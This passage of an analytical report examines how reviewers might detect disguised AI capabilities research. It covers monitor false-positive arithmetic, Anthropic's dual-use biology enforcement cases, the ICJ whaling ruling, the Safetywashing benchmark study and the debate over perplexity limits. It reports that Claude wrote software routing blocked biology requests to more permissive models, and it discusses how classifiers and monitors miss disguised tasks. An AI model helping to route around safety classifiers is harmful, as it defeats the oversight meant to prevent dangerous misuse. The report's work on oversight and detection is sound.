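The result depends heavily on how common disguised series are. If there were 1,000 of them among only 10,000 honest ones, the same monitor would flag 930 disguised and 500 honest series, and 65% of its flags would be right. The false positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per conversation or per project. The monitor that groups requests across accounts refused about 1.5% of harmless conversations. If an honest project consists of 20 conversations, each with an independent 1.5% chance of a refusal, about 26% of honest projects will have at least one refusal.

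A second review can remove many of the mistakes. Suppose a person examines every flagged series and correctly confirms 80% of the disguised ones. The outcome then depends on how many honest series the person also confirms by mistake:

| Second review | Disguised series still flagged | Honest series still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 930 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
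| Wrongly confirms 40% of honest series | 744 | 19,980 | 3.6% |
| Wrongly confirms 5% | 744 | about 2,500 | 23% |
| Wrongly confirms 1% | 744 | about 500 | 60% |

The 40% row shows what might happen if the reviewer only rereads the requests. The monitor has already flagged the honest series that reach this stage, and a person may well find them suspicious for the same reasons. To reach the lower rows, the reviewer needs evidence the monitor did not have, such as a reliable record of who the requester is or what the team did with its earlier results. Asking the team for an explanation could also help, if the reviewer can check the answer.

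The second review wrongly clears 186 disguised series that the monitor had caught, so the two checks together detect 74% of disguised series, compared with 93% for the monitor alone. If reviewers spent an hour on each series, they would need about 50,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly thirty people, and an hour is not long to understand a research project. For at least half of the final flags to be right, reviewers could wrongly confirm the flags on no more than about 1.5% of the honest series they saw.

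## Checking who is asking: dual-use biology requests to Claude

There are no public records of a company investigating the person behind a doubtful request for help with AI research, but there are a few in biology. Much of biology is dual-use, since the same knowledge can help one scientist develop a vaccine and another make a weapon. In its threat intelligence report of September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists had used Claude for dual-use biology research. It called the cases in the report notable rather than typical, so they can't be used to estimate how common such requests are. But they do show what a reviewer can learn from evidence outside the request.

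### The chikungunya application

In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could have made it more dangerous. Anthropic accepts that similar research could also lead to better vaccines and treatments. Its investigators were worried about the institution as well as the subject, because the application suggested that civilian researchers were in charge even though the work was to take place at a military research institute.

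The investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to language models. Many of the scientists were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform hid their location, and its developers used made-up accounts and unofficial resellers. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with governments and other AI companies, but the operator returned within days. Claude later helped edit papers from the chikungunya research, and Anthropic inferred from this that the project had gone beyond a proposal.

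Claude wrote much of the code for software to send sensitive biology requests to more permissive models, because the platform's developer presented the job as a fix for excessive refusals. This comes close to a disguised task, though the developer's description may have been partly true, since classifiers do block honest biologists. Claude could not tell from the programming task who the platform's customers were.

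### Evidence from outside the request

In the other four cases, the safeguards stopped less of the work:

| Research | Evidence beyond the subject | Effect of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Bird flu experiments | Hidden location, anonymous email address | Kept the researcher on weaker models |
| Grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox | Resold account, connections to a banned group of accounts | None; Claude drafted the whole application |
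| Database of venoms and software for redesigning them | Hidden location, state support | Little |
| Redesign of toxins | National research programme, deliberately vague progress reports | Little |

Anthropic banned the venom and toxin researchers for using Claude from unsupported countries, which it could establish without deciding what the research was for. A hidden location does little to separate honest requesters from dishonest ones, because any scientist in those countries has to hide their location to use Claude. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, and most were ordinary civilian science.

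The mismatch between civilian researchers and a military institute is better evidence, because most vaccine projects would not have it. The toxin researcher's instruction that Claude keep the materials' identities vague in progress reports is also better evidence. But military institutes do defensive research too, and a scientist may be vague to protect unpublished results.

Nobody has established what any of these people intended. Anthropic wrote that they had tried to obscure the purpose of their research, but it also wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm." According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company withheld names and countries partly because it was unsure of the researchers' aims. Withholding these details protects people who may be innocent, but it also prevents outsiders from checking Anthropic's reading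 of the evidence. Without confirmation of what the researchers intended, nobody can calculate a detection rate or a false positive rate from these cases.

The scientists themselves may not know the purpose of their work. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, because nobody told them the overall aim. A reviewer who interviewed one of them would have heard an honest and reassuring account. The same could happen in a split AI project, where an engineer may sincerely believe that an experiment is for safety while a manager wants it for the next product.

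### A broad classifier for the public

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the classifier routed almost all biology requests to Opus. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from researchers. Anthropic had expected many false positives and accepted them so that it could release the model to everyone else weeks or months earlier.

Anthropic narrowed the classifier on 7 August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the team rewrote the rules for what the classifier should allow, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable 5 now answers more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and biology lessons, and gives doctors more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that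 this leaves Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

In Anthropic's own tests, the revision cut biology-related handovers by about 85%. That is a large improvement for users, but the false positive rate can't be calculated from it because Anthropic did not say how many harmless requests the classifier had checked. Anthropic also did not publish a detection rate, saying only that the new classifier still generally responded to harmful and dual-use research.

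The improvement also came from the easier part of the problem. A patient asking about a blood test writes a visibly different request from a virologist planning an experiment, so better rules and examples can teach a classifier to tell them apart. The revision did not try to separate honest virologists from dishonest ones. AI research would probably be similar. A developer could teach a classifier to ignore students' questions about how neural networks learn, but more training of this kind would not help it distinguish the monitoring team from the contract company, because their requests for the long-input study were identical.

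Anthropic defends the remaining restrictions by the scale of the possible harm. If one misuse could kill a great many people, handing over a request can be worthwhile even when the chance of a bad purpose is tiny. Disguised capabilities research is different, at least for most single tasks, because one small experiment might bring a stronger model only slightly closer, and the harm depends on what many other people then do. A classifier for AI research with as wide a safety margin as the biology classifier would therefore be much harder to justify.

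Handing over biology requests to a weaker model also works only because that model is worse at biology. In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged that the older models had given mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. This is the company's own estimate, but it is plausible for difficult laboratory science. Small AI experiments, however, often need only competent programming, which the weaker models can also provide.

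### Wider access for verified researchers

The venom and toxin cases persuaded Anthropic that a classifier cannot be the only safeguard. It argued that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent from highly technical requests, so the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. In May 2025 Anthropic was already exempting some users from its classifiers after checking by hand whether their organisation was legitimate, whether they complied with Anthropic's policies and how well they protected information.

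The result is a two-tier system. The public gets Fable with the broad classifier, while life scientists can apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program for access to models whose safeguards permit more biology. Verified users still face some safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company's most capable biology model is available only to vetted organisations, and Anthropic keeps data for 30 days by default to monitor use. Progress has been slow. In late August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said that the company was still setting up an access programme for Mythos-class models with the US government and had enrolled the first participants.

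In June, the US government barred foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reported that Anthropic had no immediate way to verify who its users were, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Identity checks also take away some of users' privacy, since they may have to hand over a government document and a scan of their face. A reviewer learns little from a confirmed name unless it leads to other information, such as an employer, a publication record or an earlier ban.

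A programme can examine the project as well as the person. For example, Anthropic does a biosecurity assessment of every application for free credits through its AI for Science programme. A programme for a safety-only research assistant could similarly verify a researcher for a stated project and review the approval when the work changes. This takes more effort than approving a person once, but it prevents approval for one project from covering everything that person later wants to do.

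### Verified safety researchers

A programme for AI safety researchers would give a reviewer exactly the kind of information that the text of a task lacks. How much it would help depends on who gets verified. Take the earlier example of a broad classifier for AI research, whose results are in the first row below. Now let verified researchers bypass it, and assume that they send 70% of the honest tasks and that verified and unverified people work on the same mix of subjects:

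| Arrangement | Honest tasks flagged | Disguised tasks flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| No exemption | 4,010 | 650 |
| Exemption; verified people send 10% of disguised tasks | 1,203 | 585 |
| Exemption; verified people send 60% of disguised tasks | 1,203 | 260 |

In the middle row, verification is well worth using, because it spares 70% of the honest researchers whom the classifier would have flagged and loses only a tenth of the detections. In the bottom row, it loses more than half of them. These shares are guesses, but AI research is probably nearer the bottom row than biology is. University virologists rarely also work for a weapons maker. By contrast, the companies that do the most capabilities research employ many of the leading safety researchers, who would easily pass a check of their identity, qualifications and publications. These companies could use the same result for safety or for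 capabilities. Rejecting all their employees would avoid this problem but exclude much of the field.

Disguised capabilities research would also often lack the signs that exposed the biology cases. In a partly comparable case in AI research, Anthropic reported that people affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba had used Claude to develop infrastructure for building models, create training environments and study model designs, and had copied Claude's answers on a huge scale. They used thousands of fraudulent accounts, which gave Anthropic grounds to act regardless of their stated purpose. The report doesn't indicate that they called the work safety research. A capabilities company in a supported country could open an ordinary account under its own name and would have no location to hide, so its account might look normal even if it described a task falsely.

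Verification would also be unfair to some honest people. Independent researchers may have no institution to vouch for them, and a student's best evidence may be a supervisor's word. Anthropic's discounted plan for scientists, which is not a safety measure, is open to people who lead research at an academic or nonprofit institution, and they can then add the other members of their laboratory. A similar rule for safety research would admit a first-year student in an established group but exclude an experienced researcher who works alone. In the table, all 1,203 honest tasks that the classifier still flags come from unverified people. Some of them could offer references from funders or co-authors, or a record of published safety work, though newcomers would have the least to show.

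Someone also has to decide who qualifies. In *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons* (Ortutay, 2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun objects that AI companies are making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. Outsiders have few ways to check those judgments in biology. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of that model's chemical and biological risks, although it had let third parties review a near-final version for other dangers. Anthropic would have a worse conflict of interest in AI research, where it would be vetting its competitors' employees and researchers who look for faults in its own models, so an independent body would be better placed to do the vetting.

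### Lists of dangerous work

Biologists also agree more on what is dangerous. The Australia Group, an arrangement between governments on export controls, keeps a common list of sensitive biological materials. The World Health Organization has a list of priority diseases with the greatest potential to cause epidemics. Anthropic cited both when explaining why the venom and toxin research concerned it. A reviewer can use these lists to identify which projects to question, but still has to ask what each project is for.

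The lists do not settle hard cases. Medicines can come from controlled toxins, and new compounds may not be on any list. The application on the smallpox family passed the classifier because its declared aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

AI research has nothing as specific. The nearest equivalent is the handful of subjects in Anthropic's restriction on frontier model development, which doesn't cover small early experiments. Even when reviewers of AI research know who is asking, they would have to judge each project by its research question and whether its experiments could answer it.

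## Judging a whole programme against its stated aim: the Antarctic whaling case

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, judged a large research programme in much this way in *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* (2014). It had to decide whether Japan was hunting whales in the Antarctic for research. The judges compared what Japan did with what it said it wanted to learn, and reached a decision without ruling on anyone's private motives.

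### A ban with an exception for research

The International Whaling Commission, set up under a 1946 treaty, voted in 1982 to cut catch limits for commercial whaling to zero. Japan objected at first but withdrew its objection in 1986. Article VIII of the treaty contains an exception that lets a government give its nationals permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" and decide how many they may kill. Permit holders must process the whales as far as practicable and may sell the meat.

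Japan started its first Antarctic research programme, JARPA, in the first season after the ban began to apply to Japan. The programme killed more than 6,700 minke whales, one of the smaller species, over 18 years. A second programme, JARPA II, followed in November 2005, with yearly targets of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Its stated aims were to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model competition between whale species, follow changes in the structure of whale stocks and improve the management of minke whales. Australia took Japan to court in 2010, arguing that the research was a cover for commercial whaling.

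### Real research with another purpose

The ICJ split the phrase "for purposes of scientific research" into two requirements. JARPA II easily met the requirement that it involve scientific research, since trained staff collected and analysed data systematically on recognised subjects. The judges saw no need to define research in general. They rejected a four-part definition from one of Australia's experts because it set the higher standard of well-conceived research.

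To decide whether the killing was "for purposes of" scientific research, the judges asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. They did not ask whether the objectives were worthwhile or whether a better design existed. The motives of individual officials did not settle the matter, because governments often have several goals. Japan could hope to keep its whaling industry alive and could sell meat to fund the research, but the research objectives alone had to justify the number of whales it killed, so it could not kill extra whales to raise money.

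This approach is useful when a disguised project uses genuine research methods. A disguised AI task, for example, might be a good interpretability experiment. The reviewer can accept that the work is research and look for the parts that the stated aim does not explain.

### The whales Japan needed and the whales it killed

Japan said it killed whales only when its research required it. The ICJ accepted that nobody can examine a whale's internal organs without killing it. But the judges found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales by relying more on tagging, biopsies and sightings. When a judge asked for such an analysis, Japan offered two documents, both about the earlier programme. The first was a one-page summary of a disagreement among scientists in 1997. The second, a 2007 paper, called lethal methods "more desirable" because they could recover the cost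 of the research.

The number of whales a study needs depends on how small a change the researchers want to detect and how soon. Japan's research plan included calculations like these for the share of mature female minke whales that were pregnant, assuming that it started at 90%:

| Yearly decline to detect | Whales needed each year, six-year study | Whales needed each year, twelve-year study |
|---|---:|---:|
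| 1% | 1,617 | 213 |
| 1.5% | 663 | 87 |
| 2% | 348 | 45 |

The researchers chose six years and a decline of 1 to 1.5%. Without claiming to know better, the judges objected that the plan rarely explained such choices, although the choices consistently led to a total of about 850 whales. This supported Australia's theory that Japan had settled on the total first. Japan's expert witness, Lars Walløe, thought the total was about right, but he conceded that Japanese scientists had not always explained their calculations clearly and that funding seemed to have influenced the calculations.

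Japan chose the twelve-year period for fin and humpback whales. Even over that period, by its own calculations it needed at least 131 whales of each species a year to detect a change in the age of sexual maturity, but its target was 50. It was therefore planning to catch too few large whales for part of its research on competition between species. Yet it relied on that research to explain why it had doubled the minke target from the 400 of JARPA's last years. It also started the larger programme before the Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee had completed its final review of JARPA.

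Japan's actual catch was usually well below its target of 850 minke whales a year. It killed 853 in the first season, but averaged about 450 a year and killed only 103 in 2012–13. In seven seasons it killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. Some of the shortfall had innocent causes, including a fire on the main ship, sabotage by anti-whaling activists and a request from the Commission's chair to spare the humpbacks. But the main ship couldn't haul larger whales aboard, and Japan never revised its objectives or targets. It argued that a smaller catch would still produce useful results if the study ran longer or accepted less accuracy. The judges took this argument as a further reason to doubt that Japan had needed 850.

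The judges also had doubts about the programme's timing, output and isolation. JARPA II had no end date, and they thought a schedule with intermediate targets would have been more appropriate. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from seven and two whales and did not address the programme's objectives. There was little sign of cooperation with other Antarctic research institutions, though Walløe said the controversy over killing whales made international cooperation difficult.

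The ICJ ruled by twelve votes to four that the JARPA II permits were not for purposes of scientific research, and it ordered Japan to revoke them. The judges relied on the evidence as a whole. They didn't decide whether Japan had acted in bad faith, or whether JARPA II had the features of commercial whaling, because they read the treaty's bans as covering all whaling outside its exceptions.

The judges also found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had properly submitted its plan for scientific review in advance. A reviewer who checked only for a registered plan would therefore have passed the programme. The plan was useful later because the judges could compare it with its own calculations and with the hunt.

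### The case for trusting the researchers

The four dissenting judges thought that the majority had applied the wrong test or put the burden of proof on the wrong party. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Abraham*, Abraham (2014) argued that "for purposes of" refers to the aims actually pursued. He wrote that a badly designed study is still a study, and that its flaws do not give it a commercial purpose. He would have presumed that Japan was acting in good faith unless its methods were plainly unsuited to its objectives or its sample was plainly excessive. In his view, the majority had only accumulated doubts, and "doubts are not proof". He also thought that ruling against Japan on these grounds implied that it had been dishonest.

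Owada (2014) added that judges are not qualified to assess the design of scientific research, a job the treaty system gives to the Scientific Committee. *Dissenting opinion of Judge Bennouna* (2014) made a similar objection and held that the programme was not commercial. *Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* (2014) found it paradoxical that a programme could be scientific research without being for purposes of scientific research.

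Yusuf's paradox is the easiest of these objections to answer, because a study can be genuine and still be much larger than its question requires. The excess then needs another explanation. Abraham's objection about proof is harder to dismiss. A contributor to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, argued that the majority had not necessarily overturned the presumption of good faith, but accepted that it had never properly explained why Japan had to justify itself.

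The majority and Abraham offer reviewers of AI research different thresholds for flagging a project. Abraham's would flag fewer honest but clumsy projects and miss more disguised ones. The majority's would do the opposite, and it is easier to defend when a flag leads only to questions or a revised plan. Abraham's makes more sense when a flag means a public accusation or a ban.

### What Japan did next

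The ruling covered only the Antarctic programme. According to Southern Fried Science's *An end to Japan's scientific whaling program in Antarctica*, Japan had taken 321 whales in the North Pacific in 2012–13, three times its Antarctic catch.

Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014–15 season. It returned in late 2015 with a new research programme and a target of 333 minke whales a year for twelve years. An expert panel of the Whaling Commission had found that the proposal did not demonstrate a need to kill any. Japan also excluded disputes over living resources at sea from its acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction. In 2019 it left the Commission, ended its Antarctic hunt and openly resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

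That last step does not prove what JARPA II was for, since Japan had always said it wanted commercial whaling to resume. The new target was about 60% lower than the old one, so having to justify the number probably had some effect. But by then the programme's supporters also knew which questions they would have to answer, and a published list of questions for AI projects would have the same weakness.

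### Questions for an AI research project

The ICJ was interpreting a whaling treaty, so applying its reasoning to AI is an extrapolation, and nobody has measured how well the resulting questions would separate honest projects from disguised ones. A reviewer could adapt the factors as follows:

| Factor in the whaling case | Question for an AI project |
|---|---|
| Non-lethal methods | Did the team consider methods less likely to make AI more capable, and why did it reject them? |
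| Sample size | Do the computing, data and model size fit the safety question, or would a smaller experiment answer it? |
| Growth from JARPA to JARPA II | What did the previous experiment find, and why does the next one have to be larger? |
| Target and actual catch | Where the work departed from the plan, which parts did the team drop, and did it revise its aims? |
| Open-ended timing | What result would end the project, and when will someone check for it? |
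| Scientific output | Do the results so far help to answer the safety question? |
| Cooperation | Have the people who would use the safety result seen it or helped to plan the work? |

The reviewer would ask these questions about the whole project and check the answers against the code and experiment logs. No single bad answer should decide the matter. For example, a safety team may keep a result secret because it reveals a weakness in a safeguard, and would then have little cooperation or published output to show.

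We can apply the questions to the study of why a small model loses facts in long documents. A monitoring team and a contract company could request this study in identical words. Suppose both say they want to repair a monitor that loses information from the beginning of an AI system's records. The first request is equally reasonable from either, so both pass.

The question about size becomes useful when the requester asks for a larger experiment. Suppose the model finds 90% of the facts placed at the end of a document. By the usual statistical standards, a team needs about 200 documents for each position to detect a fall to 80% for facts at the beginning, and about 14,700 to detect a fall to 89%. A team looking for a serious blind spot can probably stop at 200, while a company improving a product may care about every percentage point. If the requester wants the larger number, the reviewer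 can ask why one point matters for the monitor's work. There may be a good reason, especially if the monitor reads millions of records.

The reviewer can also ask whether the monitor could read each record in overlapping sections, which would not require a model that handles long inputs better. This approach might fail because a harmful plan can be spread over many sections, but a team that runs a monitor will probably have considered it.

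Later work should reveal more about the project's aim. A monitoring team would test its repair on records of AI actions with harmful steps planted near the beginning. If the logs instead show six months of training on contracts and no test of a monitor, the stated aim does not explain the work. The reviewer can stop the project on that basis without proving that anyone lied. To keep its description plausible, the contract company would have to spend time and money on a good deal of real safety work.

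### Cheap experiments and copied results

The comparison with whaling fails in an important way. Every extra whale provides more meat, so a commercial purpose tends to show up as an excessive catch. But a single discovery can make an AI experiment valuable for capabilities, and that experiment may be exactly the right size for the safety question. The estimate Scher reports suggests that many such discoveries are cheap, so the experiment may be cheap too, and a reviewer may see no excess.

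The evidence also arrives slowly. The ICJ ruled more than eight years after JARPA II began and almost four years after Australia sued. Its order could still prevent future hunts, because Japan needed new permits to kill more whales. But stopping an AI project does not erase what the researchers have learned, and others who know a result can copy it without repeating the work. Reviewers would therefore have to ask about alternatives and scale before the assistant starts, and return to the other questions while the project is still small.

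A reviewer also needs a more specific aim than the ICJ required. The judges took Japan's objectives as given and could compare them with standard sample-size calculations. "Making models more reliable" is too broad for such a comparison, because almost any experiment would seem reasonable. Honest exploratory research, by contrast, could look unreasonable, because researchers often cannot say in advance how large a study they need or what result would end it, and they change direction when something surprises them. Small teams with little time for paperwork would probably give a reviewer the worst answers.

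Finally, a project can fit its safety aim perfectly and still make AI more capable. The early research on learning from human preferences would have done well on most of these questions. Its experiments were small and suited to its stated purpose, and the researchers published their findings. But comparing the work with its aim would not have revealed how useful it would be for building commercial models. Finding that out requires measuring the effect of the finished research.

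## Measuring whether finished research raised general capability

A reviewer can measure a finished model's general ability, for example with a mathematics test, without relying on its makers' description of the project. Choosing the right tests is harder, because many that researchers use for safety also reward general ability. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study led by the Center for AI Safety, examined which ones do.

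### One number for general ability

The researchers gathered results for 27 base models, which had learned only to predict text, and 26 chat models, which had further training as assistants. They used twelve capability tests on subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense.

They first arranged the results in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A test on which all the models scored between 80% and 90% then counted as much as one with results from 10% to 90%. Next they applied principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. If w(j) is the weight of test j, and the squares of the weights add up to 1, then

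capability score of model i = Σ w(j) B(i, j), summed over all tests j.

This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results and 78% in the base models'. Llama-3 70B, for instance, scored 4.58, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56. Finally, the researchers ranked the chat models by capability score and by their results on a safety test, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% when the rankings match, −100% when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated.

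An invented example with five models and two capability tests shows the arithmetic:

| Model | Knowledge (%) | Mathematics (%) | Capability score | Truthfulness (%) | Jailbreaks resisted (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 30 | 5 | −1.99 | 35 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 25 | −0.70 | 48 | 55 |
| C | 50 | 20 | −0.40 | 42 | 80 |
| D | 60 | 45 | 1.09 | 55 | 50 |
| E | 70 | 55 | 1.99 | 60 | 60 |

With two tests that rise together, the weights are equal, at 1/√2 each. Model D is 0.707 standard deviations above average in knowledge and 0.839 in mathematics, so its score is (0.707 + 0.839)/√2, or 1.09. When there are no ties among n models, the Spearman correlation is

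1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. On truthfulness, only B and C change places, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 90%. On jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its own rules, Σd² is 26 and the correlation is −30%. The truthfulness test adds little to what the capability tests already show, whereas the jailbreak test measures something else.

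### Safety tests that follow capability

To judge what counts as high, the researchers compared the capability tests with one another and found an average correlation of 67.5%. They treated anything below 40% as low. These are some of their results for chat models, with every test scored so that a higher result means a safer model:

| Area | Test | Correlation with capability (%) |
|---|---|---:|
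| Alignment | MT-Bench: a model grades conversations | 78.7 |
| Alignment | Chatbot Arena: people vote for the better answer | 62.1 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA: common misconceptions | 81.2 |
| Robustness | ANLI: text questions chosen to fool earlier models | 81.5 |
| Robustness | GCG: automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4 |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs: stereotypes | 28.5 |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval: unequal decisions about people | 33.2 |
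| Calibration | Brier score | 95.5 |
| Calibration | Root mean square calibration error | 20.1 |
| Misuse | Biological weapons knowledge | −87.5 |
| Misuse | Cyberattack knowledge | −86.0 |

For calibration, the comparison is with accuracy on general knowledge questions. The misuse figures are strongly negative because a model with more general knowledge also has more dangerous knowledge.

A gain in capability can look like a gain in safety when calibration is measured with the Brier score instead of calibration error. A model is calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident, and likewise at other confidence levels. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 95% confident and right 90% of the time. The first is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident. The Brier score, for which lower is better, adds the squared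 calibration error to a second term that shrinks as accuracy rises. In a simplified version that counts each answer as right or wrong, the first model gets 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second gets 0.05² + 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.09. A developer who reported only Brier scores could present the overconfident model as the better calibrated one.

*Safetywashing* concluded that around half of the safety tests mostly measured capability. It also found that arguments from first principles predicted the correlations poorly, since people give similar arguments for work on ANLI and on jailbreaks, whose correlations with capability differ. It held that measurement can still separate safety research from capabilities research, and recommended that anyone who publishes a safety test also publish its correlation with capability. A reviewer could use that correlation to discount a project's claims. For example, if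 a team's only evidence of safety progress is a better TruthfulQA result, an ordinary improvement in the model would probably have produced the same result.

### From many models to one project

The correlations compare finished models, most of them built by different companies in different ways, so they do not show what any one experiment causes. Across 63 adversarially trained image models, resistance to deliberately altered pictures had a correlation of −41.8% with ordinary accuracy. A reviewer relying on that figure would have expected no capability gain from AdvProp, which grew out of the same kind of training but raised accuracy.

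The correlations are also imprecise. With 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 70%, and models from the same family are not independent. Correlations also change over time. The researchers thought that ANLI might have measured something distinct in earlier models, and recommended repeating the analysis as training methods change.

Another objection is that greater capability may itself improve a safety property. A model that does not know a belief is false is likely to repeat it, and a more competent system causes fewer accidents. *Safetywashing* accepts that such improvements are real but advises safety researchers to work on problems that will persist as models grow. This advice about priorities is sensible, but it gives a reviewer no reason to suspect a team that works on truthfulness anyway.

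A reviewer would learn more by comparing one model before and after the project. Suppose a team says it has made model C from the example more truthful. The model's results rise from 42% to 50% on truthfulness, from 50% to 51% on knowledge, and from 20% to 32% on mathematics. Its capability score rises by 0.52 on the original scale, about a third of the way to model D. Among the five models, one more point of capability goes with about six more percentage points of truthfulness, so the capability gain would account for roughly three of the eight points gained in truthfulness. The other five may be real safety progress, but the project also made the model noticeably better at mathematics.

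Even this comparison needs a control, because any extra training might have helped. The control would be a second copy of model C given the same amount of ordinary training without the team's method. *Safetywashing* warns that researchers often abandon such rules when nobody enforces them, but a reviewer could make the control a condition of using the assistant.

Later work has made the single score easier to use. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used the first principal component as one intermediate step in predicting how well AI agents would perform. The Epoch Capabilities Index, maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many tests using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together. The index can therefore score a model that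 has results for only some of the tests, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. This would help a reviewer who has little time with an unfamiliar model.

### Perplexity as a limit on capability

In late 2026 the two largest American AI companies argued publicly over a simpler measure. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed it on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, adopted it in a proposal for AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Such a limit depends on a number that nobody can explain away, as does detecting disguised research, although none of the three was trying to do that.

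Perplexity is the measure on which the H3 designers compared their models with transformers. If a model gives probability p(n) to the token that really comes next at position n of a text with N tokens, then

loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(n), and perplexity = exp(loss).

Suppose a model gives the next three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its average loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, meaning it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If it raises the second probability to 1/2, its perplexity falls to about 3.2.

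Pachocki argued that most surprising new abilities come from better prediction, and published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, reports that the record covers 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities once loss reached 0.68 to 0.70, which is a perplexity of about 2 assuming natural logarithms, as is usual. He proposed that companies agree not to cross a first limit until they could understand and monitor AI systems well enough to meet a specific milestone.

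Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

Companies measure loss after pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve problems and write code, so the measurement misses those gains. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives an example from Kaplan that uses Anthropic's internal capability score. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 scored 127, 142.5 and 149, although their losses were almost the same. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) puts those losses between 0.902 and 0.904. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A rule against models with a loss below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable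 o3.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网科技 reports that he suggested also tracking the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

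Comparing companies' reported losses is difficult even if they are all honest. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the average loss per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). If two models each have a total loss of 120 on the same passage, the average is 1.0 for the one that divides it into 120 tokens and 0.8 for the one that divides it into 150. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would correct this. But the companies also used different texts, so only the shapes of their published curves can be compared (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

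Kaplan is right that loss misses a great deal, and Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much. It uses 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and corrects for differences in how they divide text. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. If this result carried over to the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

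Perplexity can also be misleading about pretrained models themselves. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the more accurate of two models does not always have the lower, and therefore better, perplexity. On yes-or-no questions, for example, a model that is right 90% of the time but always 99.9% confident has a perplexity of 2.0, while one that is right 80% of the time and always 80% confident has a perplexity of 1.65. The more accurate model scores worse because its few confident mistakes raise its perplexity sharply.

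These objections are strongest against using perplexity as the only limit, and Pachocki had proposed using it alongside other measurements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agrees that perplexity leaves out at least half the picture, but considers it useful for tracking one company's models over time. That use is closer to what a reviewer needs, since a before-and-after comparison can use the same text and tokens.

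### Results as a check on disguised tasks

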